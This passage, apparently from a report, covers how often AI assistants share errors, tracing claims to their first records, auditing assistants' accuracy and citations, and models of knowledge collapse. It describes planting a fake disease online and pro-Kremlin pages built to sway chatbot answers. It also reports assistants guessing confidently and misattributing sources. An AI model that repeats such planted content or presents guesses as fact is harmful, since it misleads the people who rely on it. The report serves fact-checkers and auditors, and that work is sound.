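The figures for newer models are similar. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine companies, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average r of 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Choosing models from different companies lowered these averages by less than 0.01. Chen also gave 330 maths problems to 67 models. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2 percent), more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models.

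Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) ran the experiment closest to a fact-checker's work. In *The Future of Facts*, they asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, without web search, whether particular statements were correct. Both models accepted the same false basketball score 17.2 percent of the time, 2.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. For closing values of the S&P 500 share index, a better-documented subject, both accepted only 3.0 percent of false figures, but that was 3.3 times the independent rate.

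An r of about 0.4 is typical in these tests, so 0.6 is pessimistic but plausible. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) reports correlations of roughly 0.38 to 0.65 between the answer patterns of five models on everyday calculations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher average, 0.77, for three models' forecasts, but that figure isn't comparable because Spiro measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome. By that measure, two forecasters who always say 50 percent have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither copied the other or knew anything about the events.

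Faulty answer keys can also inflate r, because models that all give the right answer will look as if they share a mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a question that all four models answered with D, although the official answer was B. The models may have shared a misconception, or the key may be wrong.

Choosing a second assistant from a different company may do little to avoid shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation (r) from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind of classifier, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered a great deal, but accuracy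 was a better guide to that choice than family.

A newsroom could use a subtler test to choose which assistants to pay for. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much more two models' answers shrank when compressed together than when compressed separately, adjusting for length and the mix of characters. Models whose texts had less structure in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of questions. Groups of five models chosen for having less structure in common gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than other equally capable groups.

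### The variety of what models tell people

Models can share errors on exam questions and still tell people a wide variety of things. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models about 155 topics using 200 differently worded prompts, then broke the responses into 70 million claims. They grouped claims with the same meaning and calculated how many equally common claims would give the same variety, much as the HHI, a measure of market concentration, can be converted into a number of equal-sized companies.

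Newer releases gave more varied answers than older ones in every model family except Qwen, and Gemma 3 and GPT-5 made the largest gains in a single generation. But the top Google results for the same topics were still at least 18.7 percent more varied than the answers from GPT-5, the most varied model. Letting models retrieve web pages increased variety, while larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones.

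When a model's answers are more varied, someone who asks in several ways is more likely to come across a competing claim and have a reason to check. Greater variety doesn't make the claims true or show that two models err independently. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) found in *Narrowing the Horizon* that the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant narrowed the range of climate solutions it mentioned. A model specialised in climate questions kept a broader range.

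### Tracing claims to their first record

Someone checking a single claim can't look up r for its sources, but they can find out where each source got the claim.

1. List every source that supports the claim, and next to each one, the sources it relied on.
2. Follow each trail back to the first record, made by someone in a position to know, or to the point where the trail stops.
3. Merge the sources whose trails meet.
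4. Count the first records that are left.

The fake disease bixonimania is a good case for practising this test. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made it up to show her students how information gets into language models. According to Smithsonian Magazine, her team posted two blog posts on Medium and two preprints (papers posted without peer review) in early 2024. The condition supposedly gave people sore, discoloured eyelids after too much screen time.

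Osmanovic Thunström left plenty of clues that the paper was fake. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", that the text called the whole paper made up, and that the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity still treated the disease as real, according to Futurism. ChatGPT called it probably made up, then said a few days later that it was real. In her own early tests, chatbots suggested the disease only after ruling out more likely conditions such as allergies.

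*'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* recounts that three researchers in India then cited the preprints in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which retracted their paper after the hoax came to light. Osmanovic Thunström told SEE Check she suspects that they had asked an AI for rare conditions and never read the reference it gave them. She also believes the journal article made the disease look more credible to the models. This is circular citation, in which a claim passes from one source to another and comes back looking like confirmation.

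Someone who looked up the disease before the retraction could have found eight apparent sources.

| What the searcher finds | What it relied on | Where the trail ends |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity | Pages that mention bixonimania | Osmanovic Thunström's team |
| The *Cureus* article | The preprints | Osmanovic Thunström's team |
| Two preprints | Fifty invented patients | Osmanovic Thunström's team |
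| Two Medium posts | Nothing | Osmanovic Thunström's team |

The eight sources all trace back to one, which contains no observation of a patient, so the number of first records is zero. The assistants' answers are easy to trace because the team invented the word, so every mention had to come from the team. With an ordinary claim, an assistant may answer from memory and leave nothing to trace. It is safest to count such an answer as zero first records until it can be traced to one.

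Peer reviewers are supposed to screen claims before passing them on, and they probably usually do. In this case, they let through a reference to a disease that the cited paper itself said didn't exist. A source should get credit for screening only if it did something that could have exposed the error, such as reading the cited paper.

A low count of independent sources is sometimes enough. Two assistants, a news site and the local paper may all get the $60 parking fee from the council minutes. That makes the count one, but the minutes are the official record of the vote. A high count can also mislead if, for example, the clerk and the reporter both copied a figure from a faulty agenda. Claims become harder to trace when records disappear. The preprint server has removed both bixonimania papers, so anyone tracing the claim today needs a saved copy or someone else's account of their contents.

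### When assistants retrieve text that assistants wrote

Circular citation can happen even if nobody plants a hoax. Someone publishes an assistant's answer as an article, and the assistant later finds the article and treats it as a source. Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this in *RAG Collapse* with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers.

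The simulations began with real web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. In each round, a model answered the same question ten times from the pages, then turned one or more of its answers into articles. In some simulations, these articles replaced the original pages, either all at once or one per round. In others, they joined a growing pool and competed with the originals to be retrieved. Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6 percent ended with the model giving essentially the same answer every time. In one set of tests, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases of each other rose from 22 to 89 percent.

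A single AI-written page was sometimes enough to start the collapse. Ten answers are a small sample, so a rare point can drop out by chance, leaving one fewer page that mentions it in the next round. The models also cited their own articles more than the original pages, even after the researchers allowed for differences in quality. The answers stayed varied when no AI-written pages entered.

Druck and Smith, who work for a marketing firm, tested open questions, such as who the best streamers on Twitch are, but not questions with one correct answer. Identical answers to such questions do no harm if they are right. But an early mistake could be repeated on several web pages, and someone checking the assistant's answer would find that they all agree. The simulations also left out new human writing, which would probably slow the collapse.

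Having several different models may slow a related decline, in which models get worse from training on AI-written text. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. Each copy trained on its share and wrote new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled this text, divided it again, and retrained the models on it for ten rounds. After each round they measured how well the models predicted human-written Wikipedia text.

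The single model did best at first but soon deteriorated. The group of four did best on average over all ten rounds. The group of 16 started badly because each model had little text to learn from, but it improved over time. Replacing a tenth of the AI-written text with human writing in each round also helped, but less than having more models did.

Hodel and West's models were thousands of times smaller than today's assistants, and prediction is only a rough measure of a model's knowledge. They also started each model on different text, while the big companies all train on much of the same web. Having four competing brands may therefore protect shared knowledge less than having four models did in the experiment.

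### What a second assistant's agreement is worth

If two assistants are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the second one's agreement raises the chance that a claim is true from 90 to about 95 percent. That makes a ten-second check worthwhile, but agreement between two independent sources would raise the chance to 98.8 percent. These figures come mostly from exam-style questions that models answered without web search. When assistants search, they make fewer mistakes, but they may find the same faulty page.

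Disagreement is more useful than agreement because it proves that at least one assistant is wrong. A second assistant would contradict the first on 54 percent of the yes-or-no claims the first got wrong if r is 0.4, and on 36 percent if r is 0.6. Asking the same assistant again is a poor substitute for asking a different one. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from one model provided as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings.

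Agreement is usually stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers, because two unrelated mistakes will rarely produce the same one. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families were never unanimously wrong on 530 maths problems, but were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 science questions. In one of those, all four gave an energy per mole when the official answer was per gram. Some subjects contain questions that mislead nearly every model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

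People should also ask the second assistant in a fresh conversation and leave out the first answer. Asking about the opposite claim can also help, for instance whether the fee stayed at $40, because an assistant that says yes to both versions has contradicted itself. Gorbett and colleagues found that this check exposed 30 to 78 percent of the errors that two models shared. It can't catch an error when the assistant's answers to both versions are consistent with each other.

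Having the assistant look for evidence against the claim is better still. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), researchers re-asked medical questions on which eight AI answers had agreed, this time supplying retrieved evidence against the shared answer. The majority answer changed in 14 to 27 percent of cases where it had been wrong, but in only 3 to 6 percent where it had been right. Simply telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 answers tested.

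Agreement between assistants is most useful as evidence when they lead to different firsthand records. If one links to the council minutes and the other to a story by a reporter who attended the meeting, the man asking about his parking permit has two nearly independent records of the $60 fee. He could also have got both by asking one assistant for them.

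## Auditing what assistants get wrong and what they cite

The calculations about agreement assumed that an assistant is right 90 percent of the time. Actual accuracy varies with the assistant, the subject and the month, and an audit can estimate it. The auditor asks the assistant questions with known answers, marks the replies, and repeats this every month. A newsroom or library can do this without help from the company that makes the assistant.

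### Choosing questions and writing the key

An audit should use questions that people really ask. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, took its questions from audiences' searches. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used 55,393 searches that were trending on Google. Just over half of those were about sport, so the study's averages are a poor guide to answers about tax or medicine. A town library could use the questions people bring to its desk and decide beforehand how many to include on each subject.

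The auditor should write down the correct answers, with a dated primary source for each, before seeing any replies, because a fluent wrong answer can easily sway an unsure marker. The key should also list specific mistakes to look for, since a general check for accuracy can miss them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, September 2026) reports a test of AI Overviews on 3,611 health questions, in which a language model applied marking criteria that physicians had written for each question. Of the Overviews marked on a general criterion, that they contain nothing factually incorrect, 93.4 percent passed. But where physicians had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2 percent of Overviews made one, including 28 percent of those that had passed the general check. For the parking permit, the key would give the $60 fee, cite the minutes, and list leaving out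 the exemption for residents over 70 as a mistake to look for.

Neutral questions won't show how an assistant responds to people who already hold a false belief. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) therefore paired neutral questions with leading ones, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Google objected that such leading questions are rare, which is a good reason to report the results for them separately, but not to leave them out.

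The audit also has to cover the product people use. A program can send thousands of questions through a developer interface, which companies offer to software makers, but the consumer app may add its own instructions and safeguards. In November 2026, McQue reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 percent of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, including one in three of Claude's, one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, though the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. An auditor can prepare for Anthropic's objection by typing a random hundred of the questions into the app by hand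 and publishing both sets of results.

### How many questions to ask

The usual formula for the number of questions is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the error rate the auditor expects, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence. For an error rate near 14 percent and a margin of 3 points, n is about 514. An auditor with no idea what to expect should set p at 50 percent, the worst case, which takes 1,068 questions.

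Each assistant has to answer all 514 questions. If seven assistants split them, each would answer only about 73, and its margin of error would grow to 8 points. If each month used 514 new questions, a change of less than about 4 points between months could easily be chance. Repeating most of the questions makes real changes easier to detect, because the second month's set can't happen to be harder.

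Asking a few questions many times is less informative than asking many different questions. BBC/EBU collected 2,709 answers to only 30 core questions, about 90 per question. These answers may not be independent, because a confusing story can mislead several assistants in several languages. If mistakes on the same question had a correlation of only 0.1, the 2,709 answers would be equivalent to about 270 independent ones, according to the formula for the effective number of sources.

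### Four kinds of failure

A single error rate hides differences that matter to anyone trying to fix the errors. The marker should separate at least four kinds.

| Failure | Example | What the marker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Perplexity told Czech Radio that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, which the law doesn't regulate | The answer key |
| Right answer, but the citation doesn't support it | An assistant gives the $60 fee and links to the council's page on bin collection | A copy of the cited page, saved that day |
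| Outdated answer | ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope in May 2025, a month after he died | The date on which the correct answer changed |
| Confident guess | An assistant gives next year's parking fee, which the council hasn't set | Some questions with no known answer |

An assistant can get the answer wrong, the citation wrong, or both. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. A marker who only compared the answer with the cited article might have missed that the information was out of date. Auditors therefore mark the answer and each citation separately. If they keep these records for several assistants, the records can also be used to measure how correlated the assistants' errors are.

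For a BBC/EBU study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries questioned the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Journalists marked the answers without knowing which assistant had written them, and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent. These included sourcing problems in 31 percent of answers, inaccuracies in 20 percent and missing context in 14 percent. Inaccuracy rates ranged only from 18 to 22 percent across the four assistants, but Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall share of answers with a significant problem would have been about 34 percent.

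The test conditions were slightly artificial, because each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies' crawlers let them in for the test. The models are also old by now (ChatGPT was running GPT-4o). In the BBC's share of the work, answers with significant problems had fallen from 51 to 37 percent in six months, even though the earlier round used paid versions of some assistants. The results are therefore a record of mid-2025 and a poor estimate of how assistants do today. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing them in July 2026.

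The way answers are scored can affect error rates as much as the choice of assistant. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and that nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. That is much higher than the 14 percent in the voting test, but long answers have more chances to contain an error. If an answer makes 20 separate claims and each is 98 percent likely to be right, the chance of at least one error is 33 percent. Forum AI also found that 90 percent of election answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", but this figure combines too many kinds of failure to be much use.

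An accurate answer can still leave out what the person needed. Agnoli and colleagues found that 89 percent of the accuracy points the health Overviews lost were for missing content and 11 percent were for errors. States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google's AI had become more accurate on voters' questions but still gave incomplete answers. Schaul and Duncan (2026) ran the most demanding of the election tests for *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, requesting ballot guides from six chatbots for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that wasn't taking place, and the chatbots failed to name the address's congressional district 48 percent of the time.

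### Marking the citations

Checking citations takes far longer than checking answers. ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 sources per answer in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a test of four assistants on politics, health and the environment. At that rate, 514 answers would contain about 7,500 citations. A small team could check two citations per answer, the one attached to the main fact and another chosen at random, which would cut the total to about 1,000.

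A language model can check every claim, but the result depends heavily on how strict the model is. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used three models to judge 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited videos. The share of claims judged unsupported ranged from 3.7 percent with the most lenient model to 18.7 percent with the strictest.

People should therefore check a sample of the model's verdicts and correct the total. Agnoli and colleagues used a program called HallOumi, which found support for 47.1 percent of the cited statements it could check. The researchers then marked 100 statements themselves. They found support for 67, of which HallOumi had accepted 51, and no support for the other 33, of which HallOumi had accepted 3. If T is the true share of statements with support, HallOumi should accept

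(51/67) × T + (3/33) × (1 − T)

of them. Setting this equal to 0.471 gives a T of 56.7 percent. Because the correction rests on only 100 statements, the true share could be anywhere from 45 to 69 percent. A further fifth of everything in the Overviews consisted of factual statements with no citation at all.

Xu and colleagues got a much better result for the same Google product a few months earlier. They split Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that 11 percent lacked support. The cited pages contradicted the claim or each other in 4.1 percent of cases and didn't mention it in 7 percent. Their searches were mostly short, while the health questions averaged 44 words. They also accepted a claim if any page cited anywhere in the Overview supported it, even loosely, whereas Agnoli and colleagues appear to have checked only the pages attached to each statement. The stricter test is closer to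 what people experience when they click the link beside a sentence. An Overview makes about 13 claims, so even at the 11 percent rate, nearly four in five Overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim if such claims were scattered at random.

The two studies also disagree about the quality of the cited sites. Xu and colleagues found them more credible than the ordinary results on the same page, averaging 0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, they could score only 60 percent of the citations and 49 percent of the ordinary results. On health topics, Agnoli and colleagues found that Overviews favoured commercial publishers such as WebMD over the academic and government sites that rank well in ordinary search, though the difference in quality was small.

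Health Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate or complete. Overviews without citations scored 40.4 percent on the physicians' criteria, and those with citations scored 39.2 percent. Google's model may be answering partly from memory and adding links that fit, as Abbas and colleagues saw in small open models, but Agnoli and colleagues could not test this. Auditors therefore can't rely on good citations instead of checking the answer.

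### Counting guesses

Assistants rarely admit that they don't know. In the BBC/EBU study, they refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. OpenAI researchers cited in the study attribute this to training and tests that reward a lucky guess but give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives figures of 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm calls this the "hallucination rate", which could be mistaken for the share of all answers that are false. A model that knows 90 percent of the answers and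 guesses on 59 percent of the rest is wrong on 5.9 percent of all questions, close to the 5.5 percent for a model that knows only half the answers and guesses on 11 percent of the rest.

An audit can include about fifty extra questions that nobody can yet answer, and report those results separately. If it also publishes an overall score, that score should penalize wrong answers more than "I don't know". For example, if a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses three, guessing raises the expected score only when the assistant is more than 75 percent likely to be right.

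### Assistants as fact-checkers

NPR's experiment tested whether assistants can do a fact-checker's job. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims and rates news sites, supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, along with its own fact-checks. In July 2026, researchers asked six chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) two questions about each story. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyse the claim or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion.

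The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time by NPR's fairly strict standard. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and warned only in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. NPR did not count that answer as a debunking. Each chatbot gave 30 answers, so the margin of error for any one of them is at least 15 percentage points, which is too wide to tell whether Grok is a better fact-checker than Claude.

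The chatbots also left falsehoods unchallenged less often than search engines did, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, but Bing's summaries failed on most. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Someone using a page that passed might still have had to pick one good link from several bad ones, which makes the chatbots' advantage more impressive.

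This is good performance on claims that professionals had already investigated, but it is weaker evidence of how assistants handle claims nobody has checked, where a fact-checker may have to phone a witness or ask for a document. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that published fact-checks may greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data, according to NPR. Some of the assistants' skill may therefore come from the work of the fact-checkers they compete with.

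### Pages written to sway the answers

Anyone who wants to change an assistant's answers can publish pages for it to find. The best-known group suspected of doing this is the Pravda network, a large set of websites that spread pro-Kremlin material. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims already in circulation and found that they repeated Kremlin propaganda about a third of the time. This doesn't mean that a third of ordinary answers contain propaganda, but Gorchinskaya's *Your AI butler will serve you "factslop"* treats the result as a sign of things to come.

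Sceptics reply that such pages surface mainly in data voids, subjects on which little else has been written. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the research group ISD, describes exploiting these voids as a proven way to influence chatbots. A working paper by Wack also found more errors where dubious sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. In NPR's test, AI answers mostly cited state-aligned sites about as often as search engines listed them, which suggests that the networks have no more influence over AI answers than over search results. But such sites appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a story. They may have misled Claude, or there may have been little else to cite.

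The evidence favours the sceptics on how the planted pages work, but a town whose council no reporter covers still has a problem. Most local questions have very few pages about them, and those pages can be wrong even when nobody intends to mislead. Schaul and Duncan traced many of the errors in their voter guides to inaccurate websites that seemed to be partly AI-written. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reports that a detector labelled about 16 percent of the readable pages assistants cited in one audit as AI-generated, though such detectors make mistakes.

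An auditor can look for data voids by counting the reliable pages about each claim before asking the assistants, then comparing error rates on well-covered and thinly covered claims. The auditor could also run an experiment with a fact-checking outlet, which would publish articles about a random half of the thinly covered claims. A month later, the auditor would ask about all of the thinly covered claims again. If the answers improved only for the claims with new articles, the shortage of reliable pages probably caused the earlier errors.

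### Changes and questions an audit misses

Even a monthly audit covers only a few days of an assistant's behavior. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 and found that the share of Covid queries with an AI answer had risen from 1 to 66 percent. They link the change to President Trump's executive order on online speech and say it happened "almost overnight". Two measurements a year apart can't establish either the date or the cause. Asking the same twenty questions every day would have narrowed down the date, and this takes little work if a program flags only the answers that differ from the day before.

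Companies may also correct the answers to an auditor's questions without improving the assistant more generally. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. An auditor who publishes every question may therefore see scores rise the next month while answers to similar questions stay just as bad. The auditor could detect this by keeping a random half of the questions secret and comparing scores on the two halves.

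Answers can also depend on who is asking, as MIT researchers told Hsu for *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*. Xu and colleagues used a fresh browser with no history for each search, which makes results easier to compare but misses any differences in how an assistant answers a long-time user. Volunteers could run some of the questions from their own accounts.

The hardest errors to find are on questions nobody thought to include in the audit. An auditor who had read only the newspaper story would mark "$60" correct for every resident and miss the exemption for people over 70. Librarians and town clerks hear from people who acted on a wrong answer, and those complaints are a good source of questions for the next month's audit, although they cover only the errors that somebody noticed.

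## Judging whether accurate assistants can still shrink shared knowledge

An assistant that passed every audit could still do harm if the people who rely on it no longer notice errors in other sources. Suppose it correctly answers the man's question about his parking permit, including the exemption for residents over 70. The woman read both the newspaper story and the minutes, so she could see that the story had left the exemption out. If she emails the editor, the next reader will get the full rule. The man never opens the story, so he can't notice the omission, and it stays there for everyone else.

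People who look something up often contribute to what others can learn, by correcting an error, editing an encyclopedia article, asking a question on a public forum or paying for the subscription that funds a reporter. Someone who asks an assistant may contribute nothing, which would make them what economists call a free rider, a person who benefits from a shared good without contributing to it. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug. The engineer benefits mainly from getting their own system working again, while a public write-up would mostly help strangers.

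Free riding is much older than AI. Most newspaper readers, for example, have never written to an editor. Free riding becomes a problem when too few people contribute new knowledge to replace what goes out of date.

### A simple stock of knowledge

The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose a community has a stock of checked knowledge, 10 percent of which goes out of date each year, and people add 10 units a year:

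next year's stock = 0.9 × this year's stock + additions

The stock settles at 100, where additions replace losses. If additions fall to 5, it eventually settles at 50. It is at 95 after one year and takes about six and a half years to fall halfway, to 75.

That delay depends only on how fast knowledge goes out of date. If 2 percent expires each year, the archive takes 34 years to move halfway to its new size. If half expires each year, it takes one year. An archive can look healthy long after people have stopped adding much to it, so anyone monitoring it should track new additions as well as the total.

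Halving the additions halves this stock but doesn't destroy it. The stock would disappear only if its decline discouraged people from contributing, which would make it decline further.

### How accurate advice could cause a collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model with that feedback. In knowledge collapse, shared knowledge shrinks because people who rely on AI stop contributing to it. In the model, it can shrink to nothing.

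Decisions in the model need both general knowledge that is useful to everyone, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge about a single case, such as one patient's symptoms. General knowledge can be useful by itself, but a doctor who understands no diseases gains nothing from knowing a patient's symptoms.

People's efforts to learn about their own case also produce a little general knowledge, which the community pools and passes on. Each person's contribution is too small to affect their own results, so nobody considers it when deciding how much effort to make. The AI gives only context-specific advice.

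Let X be the precision of general knowledge and Y the precision of a person's knowledge of their own case. (Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error, so higher is better.) If R is the chance that an estimate with a given precision is close enough to be useful, a person who makes effort e can expect a payoff of

R(X) × (w + (1 − w) × R(Y)) − e^α/α

Here w is the share of the value that general knowledge provides alone, and the last term is the cost of effort. Effort and AI advice both raise Y, but with diminishing returns, so good advice leaves less for effort to gain and people make less of it. A higher X encourages effort, because people who understand the general picture can make better use of what they learn about their own case. General knowledge then changes as follows:

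next X = 1 / (D + 1/(X + kNe))

N is the number of people who pool what they learn, k is how much general knowledge each unit of effort produces, and D is how much the world changes between periods. Less effort in one period means less general knowledge in the next, which discourages effort further.

Whether this ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), which is roughly the percentage by which effort changes when the reward for a little more effort changes by 1 percent. If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI shrinks the stock of general knowledge, but the stock settles above zero. If the elasticity is above 4, a stock that starts too small shrinks to zero, and once the AI passes a certain level of accuracy, even a large stock does.

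The number is 4 because, when the stock is already small, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 6, people cut their effort further, to an eighth, so the stock keeps shrinking. Even an elasticity of 4 is a strong response, since a 10 percent cut in the reward would reduce effort by about 34 percent.

### Why people can end up worse off

More accurate AI can leave everyone worse off even if each person is right to use it. Suppose people get the general part of a decision right 90 percent of the time and the part specific to their own case right 60 percent of the time, so they get both right 54 percent of the time. If AI raises the figure for their own case to 95 percent, but people then study less, which lowers the general figure to 50 percent, they get both right only 47.5 percent of the time. The effort they save makes up for some of this loss.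 No one can prevent the loss by studying harder alone, because one person's effort barely changes the general figure.

In the model, the first gains in AI accuracy help the most, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm as less of it remains. If people's initial knowledge of their own case meets a technical condition, welfare rises with AI accuracy up to a peak and then falls.

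Better pooling of human knowledge always helps, because the same effort then produces more general knowledge, which encourages more effort. This raises the AI accuracy a community can tolerate before its shared knowledge collapses. A town could pool knowledge in a searchable archive, or in a public forum where residents' answers stay available. But the tolerable accuracy rises slowly in very large communities, where each tenfold increase in the number of people pooling what they learn adds about the same amount.

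Acemoglu and colleagues also consider deliberately making the AI's advice less accurate. A regulator would withhold the advice until general knowledge recovered, then cap its accuracy at the level best for welfare. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that no company wants to degrade its own product, and that governments would struggle to agree on a worldwide limit and verify it. They prefer better pooling, which is safer because it helps whatever the elasticity turns out to be.

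### An earlier model with a narrower AI

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models the harm from what AI leaves out. Peterson represented the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with familiar ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, each of 25 simulated people could pay full price for a random sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample that omitted the tails, or do nothing. The latest 100 samples formed public knowledge. People earned more when their sample brought public knowledge closer to the truth, and they judged the options by past returns.

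In some of Peterson's simulations, each new generation assumed that the knowledge it inherited was the full range. When AI content cost the same as a full sample, public knowledge after nine generations was about 0.09 from the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1. A 20 percent discount on AI content made that distance 2.3 times as large, about 0.22, and a 50 percent discount raised it to 0.40. The damage was smaller when people learned quickly that rare knowledge had become valuable. These numbers depend on the chosen settings, so they aren't forecasts.

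An assistant that covered rare knowledge well would avoid Peterson's problem, and Wright and colleagues found that newer models mostly give more varied answers than older ones. But better answers wouldn't solve the problem in Acemoglu's model, where people can stop adding to shared knowledge even when the advice they get is excellent.

Checking may help in either case. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes Collins and colleagues' simulations of Rogers' paradox. In this paradox, low-effort copying spreads through a population without making it better off, because copiers depend on other people continuing to learn for themselves. The paradox persisted when people could also learn from an AI that tracked the population's average. It disappeared when people whose copying had failed then learned for themselves.

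### People who keep contributing

Nobody has measured the elasticity of effort in Acemoglu's model. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary widely, since licensing and liability keep doctors and lawyers learning, while a volunteer on a forum is free to stop. They propose comparing workplaces that adopt AI at different times. They acknowledge that this would measure how much visible contributions fall when AI arrives, not the model's elasticity, so researchers couldn't compare the result directly with the threshold of 4. Total collapse requires an elasticity above 4, but general knowledge can shrink at lower values too.

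The model also assumes that everyone has the same motives. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that it leaves out people whose main purpose is to maintain knowledge, and compares them to grandmothers who pass on decades of experience. They would still contribute when AI gave everyone else less reason to learn, so even a few of them would keep the stock of shared knowledge above zero.

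This is a good argument against predicting total collapse but a weaker one against predicting serious decline. In the simple stock illustration, 2 units a year from such people would keep the stock from settling below 20, but 20 is still far below 100. Some of these people, such as local reporters, also need paying readers.

### What AI can discover and what somebody has to record

The basic model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this its most vulnerable assumption and cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to biologists everywhere. The objection is even stronger in 2026, and the assumption is false in mathematics, because AI systems are proving theorems that mathematicians had long been unable to prove.

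Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this. In one extension of the model, AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge each period, so the stock can't fall to zero, though more accurate personal advice still lowers it. If AI's own discoveries increase as its advice improves, as Kallel and El Louadi suggest, the stock could grow instead. AI can also make knowledge easier to share, for example by turning the engineer's bug fix into clear documentation.

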